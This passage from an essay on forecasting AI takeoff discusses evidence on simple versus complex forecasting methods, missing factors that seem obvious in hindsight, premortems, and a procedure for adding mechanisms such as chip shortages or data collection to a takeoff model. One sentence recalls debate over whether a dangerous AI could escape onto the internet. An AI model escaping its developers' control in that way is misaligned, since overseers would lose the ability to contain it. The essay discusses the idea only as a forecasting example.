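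*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) provides the largest body of evidence against complexity. It covers 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was better or about as good in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average, and between 24% and 28% larger for every type of method. Green and Armstrong had expected simple methods to do somewhat better, but not by this much. They suggest that complexity remains popular because journals reward it and clients find it reassuring.

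The review is weaker evidence against new structure than it appears from these numbers, because it counts a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. One of the best performers in the review is a model of American presidential elections that gives equal weight to all 27 variables from nine earlier models. Its error was 48% below that of the typical earlier model. Adding variables helped in this case, without estimating a separate weight for each.

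Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude and don't claim that their search was comprehensive. Counting "similar" results in favour of simplicity hides how often the simple method won. The penalty for complexity also varied a great deal. Simple methods reduced errors by 34% in one well-known forecasting competition, but by barely 1% in a later one. Green and Armstrong think that entrants had learned from the earlier results and dropped the worst complex methods.

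Most importantly for takeoff, 62 of the 97 comparisons tested extrapolations, many of them from economic and business data over short periods. A plain trend does well when the near future resembles the recent past. Those tests provide little evidence about conditions without precedent, such as a thousandfold increase in research labour.

The AI Futures Project's work fits this reading. Calculating the Automated Coder's date from three numbers about coding uplift gives similar results to the project's full model, so the extra equations add little detectable accuracy for that date. But the three numbers aren't enough to forecast takeoff. People can also build an assumption into a simple model without noticing, as happened with diminishing returns in the April 2025 model.

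### Features that look obvious afterwards

The warning signs in data appear only after a forecast has begun to fail. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an online essay, argues that forecasters could notice some missing factors sooner, and that these factors will probably seem foreseeable in retrospect.

One of its examples is the Covid pandemic. The essay's author had expected a large difference between countries with and without lockdowns, but the difference was smaller because people stayed at home without being told to when hospitals filled up. If each infected person infects two others when life is normal but only one when hospitals are full, infections stop growing once hospitals fill up. A model with the number fixed at two predicts continued exponential growth because it omits how people's behavior changes in response to the infections it is forecasting.

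The essay calls such a forecast incongruent because it gets a narrow quantity roughly right but assumes a world that wouldn't exist if that quantity were right, such as one where restaurants stay busy while hospitals overflow. In the essay's AI examples, some people who expected AI to improve failed to foresee that a product like ChatGPT would alarm the public and make regulation easier to propose. Others spent years discussing whether a dangerous AI could escape online, even though companies had good commercial reasons to connect their systems to the internet.

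Hindsight bias could explain some of this, as the essay acknowledges. Once people know what happened, they forget the other possibilities that seemed equally reasonable at the time. Internet access is a stronger example than most because someone had already written the idea down. A commenter replied that Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had discussed the financial incentive to deploy increasingly capable AI in a 2015 publication. Forecasters can therefore best find some missing factors by reading what others have already published.

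A premortem is a way to search for the rest. In this exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised for project planning, participants imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Takeoff forecasters could do this once for each way of being wrong, imagining for example that AI still can't replace a company's programmers in 2032, or that superintelligence arrived eight weeks after AI first replaced them. Each participant writes down a cause before hearing the others, and the group then checks whether the model has a variable for it. The essay's questions serve a similar purpose. They include what the forecaster might later regret not having seen coming and which early signs would show that a trend was changing.

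A premortem only suggests what a model might be missing, and it can make those possibilities seem too likely, because vivid stories are easy to believe. An imaginative group could also find reasons to add far too many variables. The most useful result is often an observation that would count against an assumption by a set date, for example "if AI revenue has only doubled by the end of next year, the link between test scores and useful work is weaker than we assumed". Writing this down beforehand also protects against hindsight bias by recording what the forecasters expected.

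### A procedure for choosing

No forecaster has published the following steps as a single procedure. They are a synthesis of the tests and trade-offs above.

1. Decide which forecast needs improving and estimate roughly how far the factor could move it. If that is too little to affect any decision, list the factor as an omission and stop.
2. Put current data into the inputs and starting values that the model already has.
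3. Ask whether one setting of an existing parameter would be about right both early and late in a run. If so, change that parameter or widen its prior.
4. If not, write down the mechanism. Add it to the model if the likely error in the new numbers is smaller than the error from leaving it out, and let users switch it off.
5. If nobody can estimate the new numbers that well, adjust the output. If the factor is a decision that people have yet to make, state the forecast conditionally.
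6. Record what evidence would reverse the change. If the same correction keeps returning without getting smaller, go back to step 3.

A shortage of memory chips usually needs only the first two steps. AI processors can't work without memory, so a modeller can treat the shortage like a crisis over Taiwan, by entering slower growth in compute. If chips and software would each have added one doubling of effective compute a year, halving the chips' contribution for two years delays later milestones by about six months. New structure would be worthwhile only for questions that a modeller can't answer with a single figure for compute, such as how many AI researchers a company could run at once on long tasks that need a lot of memory.

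Whether scarce data requires a new structure depends on the milestone. Lifland expects a modest delay to the Automated Coder, and nobody has measured that delay well, so a small adjustment to the model's output is reasonable. But the later step to AI that matches top experts in every field may need data that people have to collect outside AI research. Suppose this step takes twelve months of research at today's speed, then six months of data collection, or eighteen in total. A parameter that makes the research 50% longer gives the same total. But if AI makes research twelve times as fast, the true total is one month plus six, or seven months, while the model with the changed parameter gives one and a half. For this step, the model needs a separate minimum time for collecting data, with a wide prior.

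Automated hardware production hardly affects when the Automated Coder arrives, since AI would have to build factories before then to make much difference. But it could greatly shorten a takeoff that would otherwise last ten years. The effect grows with AI's abilities, so no fixed growth rate for the chip supply will be right throughout. Davidson's model already contains equations that a forecaster could adapt.

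In the meantime, as a rough substitute, Halstead limits the takeoff in each simulated run to two, five or ten years, or sets no limit, with each of the four options equally likely. A twelve-year takeoff becomes one of two, five, ten or twelve years, and a one-year takeoff stays as it is. This is a good stopgap because it changes only the runs in which new factories would have time to matter, but it can't show what would happen if a government restricted the construction of those factories.

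Brief pauses at single companies can be modeled as slightly slower progress. A long pause across the industry can't be captured by a single parameter setting, because the chance of one probably changes with AI capability. A forecast of what the technology allows should therefore state that it assumes no such pause, while a forecast of an unconditional date has to model how the chance of a pause changes.
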